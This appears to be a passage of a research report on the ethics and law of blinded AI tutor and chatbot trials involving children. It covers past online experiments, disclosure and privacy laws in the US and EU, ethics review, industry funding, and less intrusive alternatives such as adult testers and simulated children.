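| Zurich | 4 | Invented identities | None | Opinions changed by false testimony | Yes, but not binding |

All four experiments are at step 4, so they cannot show how people would react to a trial that hides less. They suggest that concealment is only part of the problem. Pearson hid its experiment as thoroughly as Facebook did and gave students no more chance to refuse, but the reaction was much milder. Facebook's greater fame must explain some of the difference, but it had also tried to alter people's emotions. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study*, said the company had tested whether it could have a "deleterious effect on their users".

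The Koko case suggests the same. Some critics assumed that users did not know about the AI, but Torous's warning about untested technology and vulnerable people would apply even if Koko had clearly labeled every message. If so, besides being more open, Koko would also have needed evidence that the drafts were safe, or a reviewer who could ask for it.

All four cases drew complaints about the lack of consent. *Emotional Contagion*, from the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, names this and the lack of meaningful outside oversight as the two main problems with the Facebook study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that participants must be told about even low risks because they are providing a service to researchers. Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* goes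 further and treats the lost chance to opt out as a harm in itself, which is close to Um's view of deception.

Accepting a website's terms does not give people that chance. *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing* (Kuhs, 2016) describes such terms as contracts that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. Users rarely read them, and companies often reserve the right to change them without notice. Kuhs concludes that data policies should never count as informed consent to research intended to manipulate behaviour. That conclusion seems even clearer for a thirteen-year-old whose school has told her to use the site.

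The public anger shows that some people mind such experiments a great deal, but not how many people do. Journalists quote people with strong opinions, and most of Facebook's 689,003 participants probably never found out that they had taken part.

### Is the objection to experiments themselves?

Companies constantly change their products without testing the changes or asking anyone. At the time of the controversy, Facebook chose what to show each user from an average of about 1,500 items at any moment. In 2013 it changed the feed to include more news stories, a far larger intervention than the experiment, without asking for each user's consent. If Facebook may show everyone fewer cheerful posts on an engineer's judgment, it seems odd to forbid it from first testing that change on a small group for a week.

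The study also had a better purpose than its critics sometimes acknowledged. Earlier researchers had suggested that seeing other people's good news on social networks makes users feel worse about their own lives. If so, the ordinary feed would have been harming users every day, and Facebook could not have known without some kind of research. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer made a similar case in a letter to *Nature* that 32 other ethicists signed. She argued that the experiment was controversial but not an egregious breach of ethics or law, and that nobody benefits if companies may study users for profit but are punished for sharing what they learn.

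Punishing companies for publishing their experiments could make matters worse by encouraging them to keep results secret. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review (2014) that Facebook's emotions study stood out because it lacked explicit consent and its results became public. Quartz's *Facebook's social experiments appear far more extensive than its now-infamous emotions study* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Facebook's data scientists had run hundreds of tests with little oversight. Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) argues that unpublished tests probably carry more risk for users and bring less benefit to society, yet attract less criticism.

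Michelle Meyer later tested whether people dislike experiments even when they have nothing against the options being compared. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas that included healthcare, the design of self-driving cars and poverty reduction. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections caused by tubes inserted into patients' veins. Some participants read that the director had safety instructions printed on doctors' badges, and others read that the director put the same instructions on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other, planning to adopt whichever saved more lives. Each participant read about just one decision and rated how appropriate it was.

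People often rated the experiment as inappropriate, even though other participants found it appropriate to give everybody the badges or everybody the posters. Meyer and colleagues call this the A/B effect. It was just as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge, and it persisted when there was no reason to prefer either option. Some participants seemed to think a director needs consent to impose a policy on half the patients but not on all of them. Others seemed to assume that experts already know what works. Neither belief fully explained the effect.

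Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies of corporate experiments, people found an experiment acceptable when they accepted all the policies in it, even if the experiment involved deception or lacked consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they also disliked the experiment, but less than the policy itself. So people may be less averse to experiments in general than Meyer and colleagues' results suggest. The two teams used different scenarios, and a school can't infer from either result what its pupils' parents will think.

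The A/B effect is also a poor explanation for the anger at Facebook or the Zurich researchers. Few people would accept a feed that permanently hid their friends' good news, or a forum full of invented assault survivors, so critics could object to these treatments without disliking experiments. Pearson's experiment is a better example of the effect, since most people would probably accept learning software with or without encouraging messages.

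Even where the effect exists, it does not prove that the objectors are confused. Someone who accepts a new hospital policy may trust that the director chose it for the patients' benefit. If the director runs an experiment instead, patients learn that the director doesn't know which option is better, and perhaps that they are helping to answer a question for somebody else. They can reasonably want to be told this. People could also resolve the inconsistency by asking for more consultation about untested changes as well, which is the opposite of what companies prefer.

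Hidden experiments also give companies more power over users. When a company changes a product for everyone, users can compare notes and complain together, but in a hidden experiment each user sees only one version and may not realise that other people have a different one. The company can see all the results, decide what to do with them and keep them to itself. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* adds that deceptive studies may erode public trust even when there is a methodological reason for the deception. The Zurich case illustrates this, because r/changemyview depends on people believing that those who disagree with them are sincere.

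None of this rules out experiments on online platforms. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical without qualification, but also defend transparent experiments that serve the public. Of the critics' complaints, the easiest to remedy is that users had no way to refuse, and Meyer's argument for testing products is just as strong if they can.

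### What carries over to hiding only the model

The central complaint against Facebook and Pearson was that people could not refuse an experiment they had never heard of. That complaint does not apply if a school compares two AI maths tutors at step 1 of the scale, where families know about the trial and can refuse. The complaint against the Zurich researchers does not apply either, as long as the tutors do not pretend to be human. Facebook could have run something like a step 1 trial by inviting adults to let it hide some positive or some negative posts for a week without telling them which. Volunteers might have written differently because they knew about the study, but all of them would have known, so the comparison between the groups could still have been fair.

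Other complaints about these experiments do apply to a blinded tutor trial. A dangerous model is still unacceptable if only its name is hidden, and a family's agreement does not replace evidence that each tutor is safe. The trial should exclude any tutor that parents would object to the school giving every child. The researchers also have to ask families directly. Pearson did not even ask the colleges, but if a school accepted a trial on behalf of all its pupils, they would have no more choice than Pearson's students had.

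The Cornell and Zurich cases show two ways ethical review can fail. An ethics committee should see the full design before a trial starts, including any part that a company will carry out, and the researchers should have to follow its conditions. In a trial of a product for children, the researchers should also record participants' ages so that they know how many minors took part. That number is still unclear for Facebook's experiment, more than a decade later.

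Some parents may dislike the random draw even if they would happily accept either tutor. Researchers can explain that nobody yet knows which tutor teaches better and that the school would otherwise have to choose without knowing. Some parents will still say no, and they are entitled to do so without proving that their objection is consistent.

These experiments don't show how many parents would refuse a blinded trial, because they mostly involved adults and hid far more than a model's name. A school could find out cheaply by adapting Meyer and colleagues' method. It could ask some parents what they think of giving every pupil the first tutor, others about giving every pupil the second, and a third group about a blinded trial that families can decline. If the third group objected much more than the other two, the school should ask them why before enrolling any children.

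## Which rules bind a company that tests its own product on children?

Suppose the company behind a homework app wants to know whether a cheaper AI model teaches as well as its current one. For a month it switches a random half of its users, most of them aged 11 to 15, to the cheaper model, then compares quiz scores. It pays for the test itself and tells nobody. In most of the United States, it doesn't need an ethics committee's approval. Laws on privacy, chatbots and consumer protection still apply, but legislators rarely wrote them with experiments in mind, so these laws restrict some kinds of concealment far more than others.

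### When research rules reach a company

Whether the federal research regulations, 45 CFR 46, apply depends mainly on who conducts or funds a study, rather than on its size or risk. A company can also argue that an A/B test isn't research as the regulations define it, because it aims to improve one product, not to contribute to generalisable knowledge. That is usually true of a test of button colours, but the argument is less convincing if the company later publishes the result as a discovery about how children learn.

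If a federal grant funds the study, the regulations apply even when a company supplies the app and most of the staff. Working with a university often has a similar effect, because many universities review all research their staff do on people, whoever pays for it. But they review only their own staff's part of a study, which is why Cornell did not review the Facebook experiment.

A medical claim can bring in the FDA's rules, which apply regardless of funding. The FDA looks at a product's intended use, which it infers largely from how the company describes the product. A chatbot described as a study aid could fall under the rules if the company instead described it as a treatment for an anxiety disorder.

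Journals also have some influence, since many ask authors whether an ethics committee approved the study. But they ask after the trial is over, and the question has no effect on a company that never meant to publish. Leading medical journals also refuse trials that researchers did not register in advance, but only if the trial measures a health outcome, so the rule doesn't cover a trial that measures how well children learn fractions.

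State law can extend the federal research regulations to privately funded studies. In 2002, after the *Grimes* judgment on lead paint research, Maryland passed a law requiring anyone who conducts research on people there to follow those regulations, whoever funds the work. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued in 2014 that this law covered Facebook's experiments. An app with users across the United States will have some in Maryland, so private funding doesn't necessarily exempt the company from the regulations. The company could still argue that its test isn't research.

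### Hiding that an AI is answering

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first state law written specifically for companion chatbots, according to SmarterArticles. As enacted, it defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition probably excludes a tutor that discusses only fractions but includes a general chatbot that remembers a teenager's friends and asks about her week, even if she mostly uses it for homework.

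An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell her that she is talking to an AI. At least every three hours during a conversation, it must also remind her to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. These duties depend on what the operator knows, although SmarterArticles summarises the law as requiring age detection. It is unclear whether a software estimate that someone is under 18 counts as knowledge. Researchers who recruit children through a school do know that their users are minors.

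SB 243 doesn't require operators to name the model, mention a comparison or announce an experiment, so it doesn't rule out steps 1, 2 and 4 of the scale. At step 3, it prohibits an AI companion from posing as a human to a child. It also limits what can differ between the arms. A company can't test whether teenagers chat longer without the three-hour reminder, because omitting it from one arm would break the law.

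General consumer law may cover tutors that aren't companions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims and omissions, and when a company targets children, the FTC considers how a child would understand them. A company could therefore break the law by presenting an AI as a teacher called Claire, even if the AI only discusses maths.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companion chatbots for under-18s. In October, SmarterArticles reported that the bill had passed committee unanimously and was awaiting a full Senate vote. If it became law, Americans under 18 could not take part in a trial of a companion chatbot, blinded or not.

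The European Union has a broader disclosure rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers maths tutors as well as companions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change this duty or its starting date. It gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate.

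The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule strictly for children, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Children must get a notice they can understand by the time they first use the system, and will probably need reminders. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" isn't enough. A trial that replaces the brand name with "Tutor" would therefore need something like "AI tutor" in the EU. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that an AI is answering, but the Commission doesn't think providers can rely on this for a product open to the general public, including children. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

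None of this requires the provider to name the model, so a trial at step 1 can comply easily. At step 3, telling families that a child may be talking to a person or an AI is probably not enough. The families have then agreed to the concealment, but Article 50 requires that a child in the AI arm know she is talking to an AI, and this warning doesn't tell her. The Commission also rejects general statements such as "Services on this website use AI".

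Some trials at step 3 remain possible because the Act doesn't cover systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The European Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a spoken conversation with an AI from one with a human. The exclusion doesn't apply if the same system is also in service for another purpose, so a company can't rely on it to hide the AI in its ordinary homework app. A research-only tutor built on a commercial model is harder to classify. Research ethics standards and data protection law apply whether or not the exclusion does.

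Article 50 also covers only direct interaction. The Commission doesn't require disclosure when humans are the main participants in the conversation and properly review and send the AI's drafts. The LearnLM and Eedi trial took place in Britain, where the Act doesn't apply, but its design fits this description fairly well because a teacher checked every message. A tutor who approved drafts without reading them would not be reviewing them properly. Article 50 also doesn't cover a human who pretends to be an AI, as in the experiment by Vu and colleagues. A trial can therefore comply with Article 50 and still deceive a child about who wrote the messages.

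### Consent to testing before launch

The AI Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems on the public. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes education among the high-risk fields. But the Act lists only certain uses within education, such as deciding who is admitted to a school or evaluating what pupils have learned, including to steer their later lessons. A chatbot that marks a child's answers and chooses her next lesson is therefore probably high-risk, while one that explains fractions when she asks probably isn't.

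For these systems, the amended text of *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the company to send a testing plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit authorisation. Testing can last six months and may be extended by six more. The company must appropriately protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Any ethical review that other laws require still has to take place.

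Participants must also give informed consent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, they must first learn the nature and objectives of the test, how long they will take part, and that they can refuse or leave without giving a reason. The article doesn't require the company to name the underlying model, so the company can hide which of two models a child has. But it would struggle to explain the test's nature and objectives without mentioning the comparison, and it could not run the test unannounced. The US regulations let an ethics committee waive consent for some low-risk studies, but these articles have no such waiver outside law enforcement.

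The list does include contact details for the provider or its legal representative. This is harmless if one company is testing two models in its own app, but if rival companies provide the two tutors, the form must give details for both. A participant who leaves can also request the immediate and permanent deletion of her personal data, so the company can't refuse because a deadline in the consent form has passed. The articles don't specify who consents for a child, which leaves that to national law.

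The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, including toys and medical devices. They also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in fields such as education, and until 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover Articles 60 and 61, which are in a different chapter of the Act, but it makes them easy to avoid. Until December 2027, a company can launch a high-risk education system without meeting the main requirements. Since Article 60 covers only testing before launch, the company could then run unannounced A/B tests on its users. Even after that date, Article 61 will not require consent to A/B tests of a product already on the market.

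### Telling families who receives the data

Privacy law creates a problem specific to blinding. When a child types a question into a homework app, the app may send it to another company's model. If the privacy notice has to name that company, the family can work out which model the child is using.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services directed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators know they are collecting such a child's data. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company that shares a child's data with third parties must now tell parents the names or specific categories of those third parties and why it is sharing the data. It also needs separate parental consent for any sharing that isn't integral to the service, and the FTC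 doesn't regard sharing data to train AI as integral.

A model's supplier might not count as a third party if it uses the child's messages only to produce answers. The COPPA rule excludes from that category companies that support a service's internal operations and use the data for nothing else. Keeping the conversations out of training would therefore simplify the notice and protect the children. If the supplier does use them for training, parents must be able to refuse training and still let the child use the app.

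The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives companies less leeway. When a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, or which categories of recipients will. A supplier counts as a recipient even if it only follows the company's instructions. The law covers teenagers as well as younger children, and the United Kingdom has kept very similar rules. The EU's rules may change, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that proposals to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process.

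### Would a list of every supplier solve the problem?

One solution is to name every candidate: "Your child's messages will go to either Company A or Company B, and we will tell you which on 1 July." This works well at step 1, because families get the names before they decide and the notice is the same in both arms. If the two companies keep data for different lengths of time or store it in different countries, the notice can describe both sets of terms.

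Blinding is harder to maintain once a family asks who received its data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask this are generally entitled to the recipients' names, even if the privacy notice listed only categories. The company normally has a month to answer, so in a ten-week trial, a parent who asks in the first week could learn the supplier before the trial is half over. The GDPR lets countries restrict this right for scientific research if answering would seriously impair the study, and the United Kingdom has such an exemption. A university trial might qualify, but it is doubtful that a company's routine A/B test would.

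If no exemption applies, the company has to answer a family's request to know which model their child used. It can tell families in advance that a request will reveal the model, ask them not to tell the child, and keep the child's results in the analysis. A few requests would do little damage to a large trial. A security breach at one supplier would do more, because the company might have to notify every affected family, and they would all be in the same arm.

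A list of suppliers doesn't make a trial at step 2 lawful either, because the GDPR also requires the company to explain what it will use the data for. Many apps use several suppliers, so a parent might read the names without suspecting a comparison. European regulators have given "We may use your personal data for research purposes" as an example of wording that is too vague. A company that wants to compare two models on children should expect to have to describe the comparison more plainly.

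Sending every message to both suppliers would make the recipients identical in the two arms, but it would give children's data to a company that doesn't need it, which conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. A better option is to run both models on the same cloud service, since some services host models from several developers. If the developers never receive the messages, the recipient is the same whichever model answers. Families should still see the models' names before they agree, because they may care about how the models behave as well as where the data goes.

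### School records and the UK Children's Code

The UK's data protection regulator issues the Children's Code for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under the code, a company should treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, assess the risks before it starts, and explain its use of data in language that suits the child's age. The regulator thinks a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The code doesn't mention blinded trials, but an unannounced test would be hard to reconcile with its transparency standard. When a school provides the app, the code may not apply if the company only follows the school's instructions, but a test that serves the company's own purposes would go beyond those instructions.

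In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts how federally funded schools share pupils' records. Schools usually need written parental consent, except for studies that an organisation conducts for or on behalf of the school to improve instruction. A trial to help a district choose between two tutors could qualify for this exception, but one to help a company cut its costs probably couldn't, even with the same pupils and test. FERPA doesn't require schools to tell parents which AI model is answering, and complying with it when sharing test scores doesn't give a school permission for an experiment.

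The table applies the four steps to each law separately. "Open" means only that the law in question doesn't prohibit the concealment.

| Law | Step 1: which disclosed model | Step 2: the comparison | Step 3: AI or human | Step 4: the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Open | Open | An AI can't pose as human to a known minor | Open |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Open | Open | Closed, except for research-only systems and properly reviewed drafts | Open |
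| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 (high-risk systems before launch) | Open | Probably closed | Probably closed | Closed |
| COPPA (under 13) | Open, but third parties need disclosing | Open on the same terms | No specific rule | Open, but parents must still consent to data collection |
| GDPR and UK equivalent | Open, but an access request may reveal the supplier | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Every law in the table allows step 1. Several also allow step 4, even though it gives families the least choice, because they regulate the product or the data rather than the experiment.

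### Who reviews a company's trial

When no law requires an ethics review, the company can decide whether to have one and who does it. An in-house committee can inspect the software and approve a test within days. It is also the only kind of committee likely to see the many small A/B tests that companies never publish. But its members work for the company that wants the trial to go ahead, and managers may be able to overrule them. Outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind's committee asked hard questions about the Eedi trial.

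Commercial ethics boards review studies for a fee. They have no stake in whether a tutor works, but they want repeat business. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three of these boards a fake study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. So paid reviewers will sometimes reject a study, but a company free to choose its board can then take the study to another.

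University committees don't depend on fees from the company and often have more experience with schools. They are usually slower, and may not know enough about chatbots to ask whether an update could change one arm of the trial halfway through. Universities also have their own interests, such as research grants and partnerships, and *Grimes* showed that their committees can side with the researchers.

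For a blinded trial with children, an outside committee that sees the whole design is better than an in-house committee alone. The company's own experts can still check the technical details first. The outside committee's power to stop the trial matters even more. The University of Zurich's committee could not stop the Reddit experiment.

Regulators can also examine a company's tests afterwards. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to hand over information on how they protect minors. According to SmarterArticles, the information included the protective measures they had tested or deployed for each age group. Such orders can uncover unpublished tests, but they come too late to protect the children who took part.

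### Who pays, and on what terms

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers outside researchers $5 million, with up to $1 million per project, to study how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. Applicants who want to involve minors must explain how they will handle ethics review, consent, assent and disclosures of harm. US law would require less of a company running the same study on its own users.

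A "panel of internal experts and advisors" chooses the projects. The programme page doesn't name the members or make clear whether any advisors are independent of OpenAI. The panel judges projects partly on how well they complement OpenAI's internal research agenda and whether the findings would be trustworthy even if they were unfavourable to AI companies. It may prefer research involving ChatGPT.

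Researchers must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report with their methods, results and limitations. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't make it a condition of funding. The page doesn't mention preregistration, which means publicly recording the main outcome and the planned analysis before the results are in. Without it, a team that set out to measure exam scores and found no effect could report an improvement in confidence instead, and readers might never know that the main outcome had changed.

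SmarterArticles points out that the public terms give OpenAI no right to review or delay a publication. However, OpenAI may require grantees to sign an agreement, which the page doesn't describe. Researchers should check it for a guaranteed right to publish. SmarterArticles also argues that the early 2027 deadline leaves time only for surveys, interviews and analysis of existing data. That seems too pessimistic. The deadline is for a progress update, and OpenAI asks for early findings only "where appropriate", so a term-long trial could report its results later.

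The objection to company funding applies even when nobody falsifies data because, as SmarterArticles argues, whoever sets the questions influences the answers. A programme can fund excellent studies of which safety features help teenagers but none on whether teenagers would be better off without the product. Researchers who hope for another grant may also avoid questions the company won't like.

In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. The sponsored studies were no worse on standard measures of bias and were more often satisfactorily blinded. Blinding can stop a sponsor's staff from favouring their product during a trial, but the sponsor can still choose a weak competitor for the comparison or leave a disappointing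 result unpublished. AI companies may behave differently from drug companies, but they have similar incentives.

There is also a good case for companies funding this research. Companies profit from children's use of their products, so it is fair for them to pay to find out what the products do. Public funders have limited budgets and can take longer to award a grant than a company takes to replace its model. Companies also control things that researchers need, such as usage records and the ability to assign users to different models at random. OpenAI's page doesn't offer grantees either. Without the company's help, researchers can still build their own interface and put two models behind it, but they can't run a blinded comparison inside ChatGPT.

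Refusing all company money would probably leave more of this research to the companies' own staff, who have even less independence. A better response is to insist on stricter terms, some of which OpenAI has already accepted elsewhere. In November it pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* describes a charter under which research teams control their own conclusions and findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. That money is for developing ways to measure AI's effects on children, not for testing a particular product, so an embarrassing result is less likely. But OpenAI could offer the same terms for a trial of ChatGPT.

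## When is a blinded trial with children justified, and what could replace it?

Researchers should enrol children only if they can't answer the question without them. They should hide information only if an open trial would give a misleading answer, and then as little as possible. A company can have no good reason to involve children even if it obeys every law, submits its plans to an outside ethics committee and lets researchers publish whatever they find.

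A study can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A study of whether twelve-year-olds learn more about fractions from one tutor than from another needs twelve-year-olds, but researchers may be able to run it without hiding anything from them. A test of whether a chatbot will help a girl conceal an eating disorder does not need a child, because an adult can type the request.

Many children already use these products. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a safety assessment by a US child safety group, cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. A supervised trial may be safer than what those children do at home, and excluding them from research would leave parents and schools without evidence. These are reasons to study children, which can be done without a live trial, but they don't justify hiding anything from them.

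### Adults, experts and written exchanges

StudentBench compared its 13 AI tutors using only adults. Blinding a trial with adults raises few ethical worries, and the trial can reveal that a tutor makes mistakes or bores people. But it can't show how well the tutor suits a twelve-year-old who reads slowly and is new to the topic.

Adult results are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026), in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, cite MIT Media Lab research in which lonelier adults reported more emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They expect lonely teenagers to be drawn to such products too. Although that is an inference, it is enough reason to delay a trial with lonely teenagers, whereas finding no harm in adults would not have been enough reason to start one.

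Experts can also rate transcripts without knowing which model wrote them. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on mental health conversations with simulated teenagers. Ten clinicians checked 30 of the conversations blind, with three clinicians to each conversation. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 judgements (93%), though most of these were about whether a safety criterion applied. Clinicians can judge whether a reply was sound, but they cannot tell from a transcript whether a frightened thirteen-year-old would have followed it.

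Children can judge written conversations without having to confide in a chatbot. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot used a "relational" style, with phrases like "I've got your back". In the other, it was kind but stated that AI has no feelings. On a five-point scale, the adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). More of them preferred the relational style than the other one. Parents were more likely than adolescents to prefer the other style, so a panel of parents can't stand in for their children.

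According to the abstract, adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than for trust. The student's lines also differed between the conversations, which may have affected the ratings. Because the adolescents read ten lines about someone else's bad day rather than talking to a chatbot every night for a month, the method can show which style appeals to teenagers at first, but not how using it affects them.

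### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

Adults can pose as teenagers. In 2025 researchers from a watchdog group did this and found that ChatGPT would write a suicide letter to a child's parents if asked, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2026 Common Sense Media published its test of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August, and rated it an "unacceptable risk". *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported failures in five key areas.

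The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table compares the replies to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Any resource (a hotline, a specific professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
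| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance, especially in replies about depression, where it was from 63% to 3%. But the two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain the difference just as well as the new teen settings could. Common Sense Media acknowledges this. It did not calculate how closely its raters agreed.

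The method's great advantage is that adults can type things no researcher could ask a child to type. One persona, for example, was a 13-year-old who asks how to cut herself more deeply. The testers also found unplanned evidence that a company's product testing can reach an apparent teenager in the middle of a crisis. After a tester described four days without sleep and hearing voices, a message interrupted the conversation with a request to choose between two responses, as feedback on a new version of ChatGPT.

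The homework tests show the method's limits. When testers asked for a finished assignment with Study Mode off, a reminder offering Study Mode appeared 91% of the time. ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. So the reminder doesn't stop a determined pupil, but the testers had already decided to ignore it. Measuring how often teenagers accept the offer, and whether they learn more when they do, requires real teenagers. Similarly, a readability formula rated the matched mental health replies at about a tenth-grade level after the launch, up from eighth grade, but it can't measure what a 13-year-old would understand.

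OpenAI disputes the findings, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports its three main objections. The first concerns parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours and others for longer. It doesn't give the number of each, so it is hard to tell how much of the result still holds.

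The objection doesn't apply to an older account on which testers ran 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource. Those prompts produced two alerts to the parents. Some of them may not have warranted an alert, but two is still very few.

OpenAI's second objection is stronger. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. They did this for seven days, but OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks to estimate an age. The system also uses signals such as the time of day, which an adult at work may not reproduce well.

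Third, OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching under-18s over the same period. Both results could be true, because Common Sense Media repeated the same prompts, whereas OpenAI's total also depends on how many teenagers use ChatGPT and what they ask. OpenAI's data have the advantage of coming from real conversations, but outsiders would need the rates and the method to evaluate them.

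Common Sense Media has interests too. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, makers of products it evaluates partly fund its institute, though it keeps editorial control. Its disagreement with OpenAI is mostly about facts that the two could settle by publishing more data, without experimenting on children.

### Language models playing children

A language model can also play the child, which makes it practical to repeat tests thousands of times. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations this way. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without special instructions, and 24.9% when told that the user was 13 to 17 and how to protect them. A chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these figures are higher than the share of individual conversations that went wrong.

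Simulation also lets researchers continue the same conversation in several ways and compare the results, which is impossible with a real child. When a chatbot refused a request, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. The simulated teenager accepted the refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. Without the special instructions, pushing back raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points.

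How far such results apply to real teenagers depends on how realistic the simulation is. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no adolescents checked it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) asked three people to rate 100 questions from a model playing a child aged 7 to 11. The raters judged 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like.

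Language models can imitate a child's speech more easily than a child's thinking. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading questions. In the half of the sample used for comparison, pupils answered 68.7% correctly. Six models were told to answer like a typical fifth grader, who may get things wrong, and scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did, and more capable models were less realistic. Limiting the models' memory of the text narrowed the gap.

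In interviews reported in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), teachers who had tutored simulated students found the students' language too complex and their emotional responses lacking. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which tests models against 2,000 real tutoring conversations, cautions that developers can't easily tell whether a system built with simulated students is reliable unless they check those students first.

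Simulated pupils pose a serious problem for comparing tutors. In *ToST*, Ling and Yu (2026) tested maths tutors on simulated pupils, who solved 48.5% of a set of school problems before tutoring. They solved 98.2% after tutoring by the researchers' own system and 98.6% after tutoring by GPT-5, so the test could barely distinguish between the two tutors. The simulated pupils may also have known the method before tutoring, whereas real pupils have to learn it and still remember it a week later.

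Simulated children are more useful for finding a product's problems than for showing that it has none. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) claim only that their simulated children are plausible, because the large collections of real conversations needed to validate them don't exist. They argue that a model which fails with a plausible child is worrying even if no real child is quite like that. This is convincing, but a model that passes may still fail with a real child who behaves in a way nobody thought to simulate.

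### Leaving the trial open

If researchers need children, they may not have to hide anything from them, as long as they blind the markers. The Medly trial came close to this design, but the pupils' own teachers checked the marks, and more pupils dropped out of the group without the product. Uneven dropout is probably less of a risk when both groups get a working tutor, but the risk grows if only one tutor has a famous name.

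| Question | Least intrusive method likely to answer it | Children needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tutor make mistakes or give answers away? | Adult testers and simulated pupils | No |
| Does a chatbot respond soundly to a mention of self-harm? | Adults posing as teenagers, with experts rating the replies blind | No |
| Which style do teenagers trust at first sight? | Teenagers reading written exchanges | Yes, but not in a live chat |
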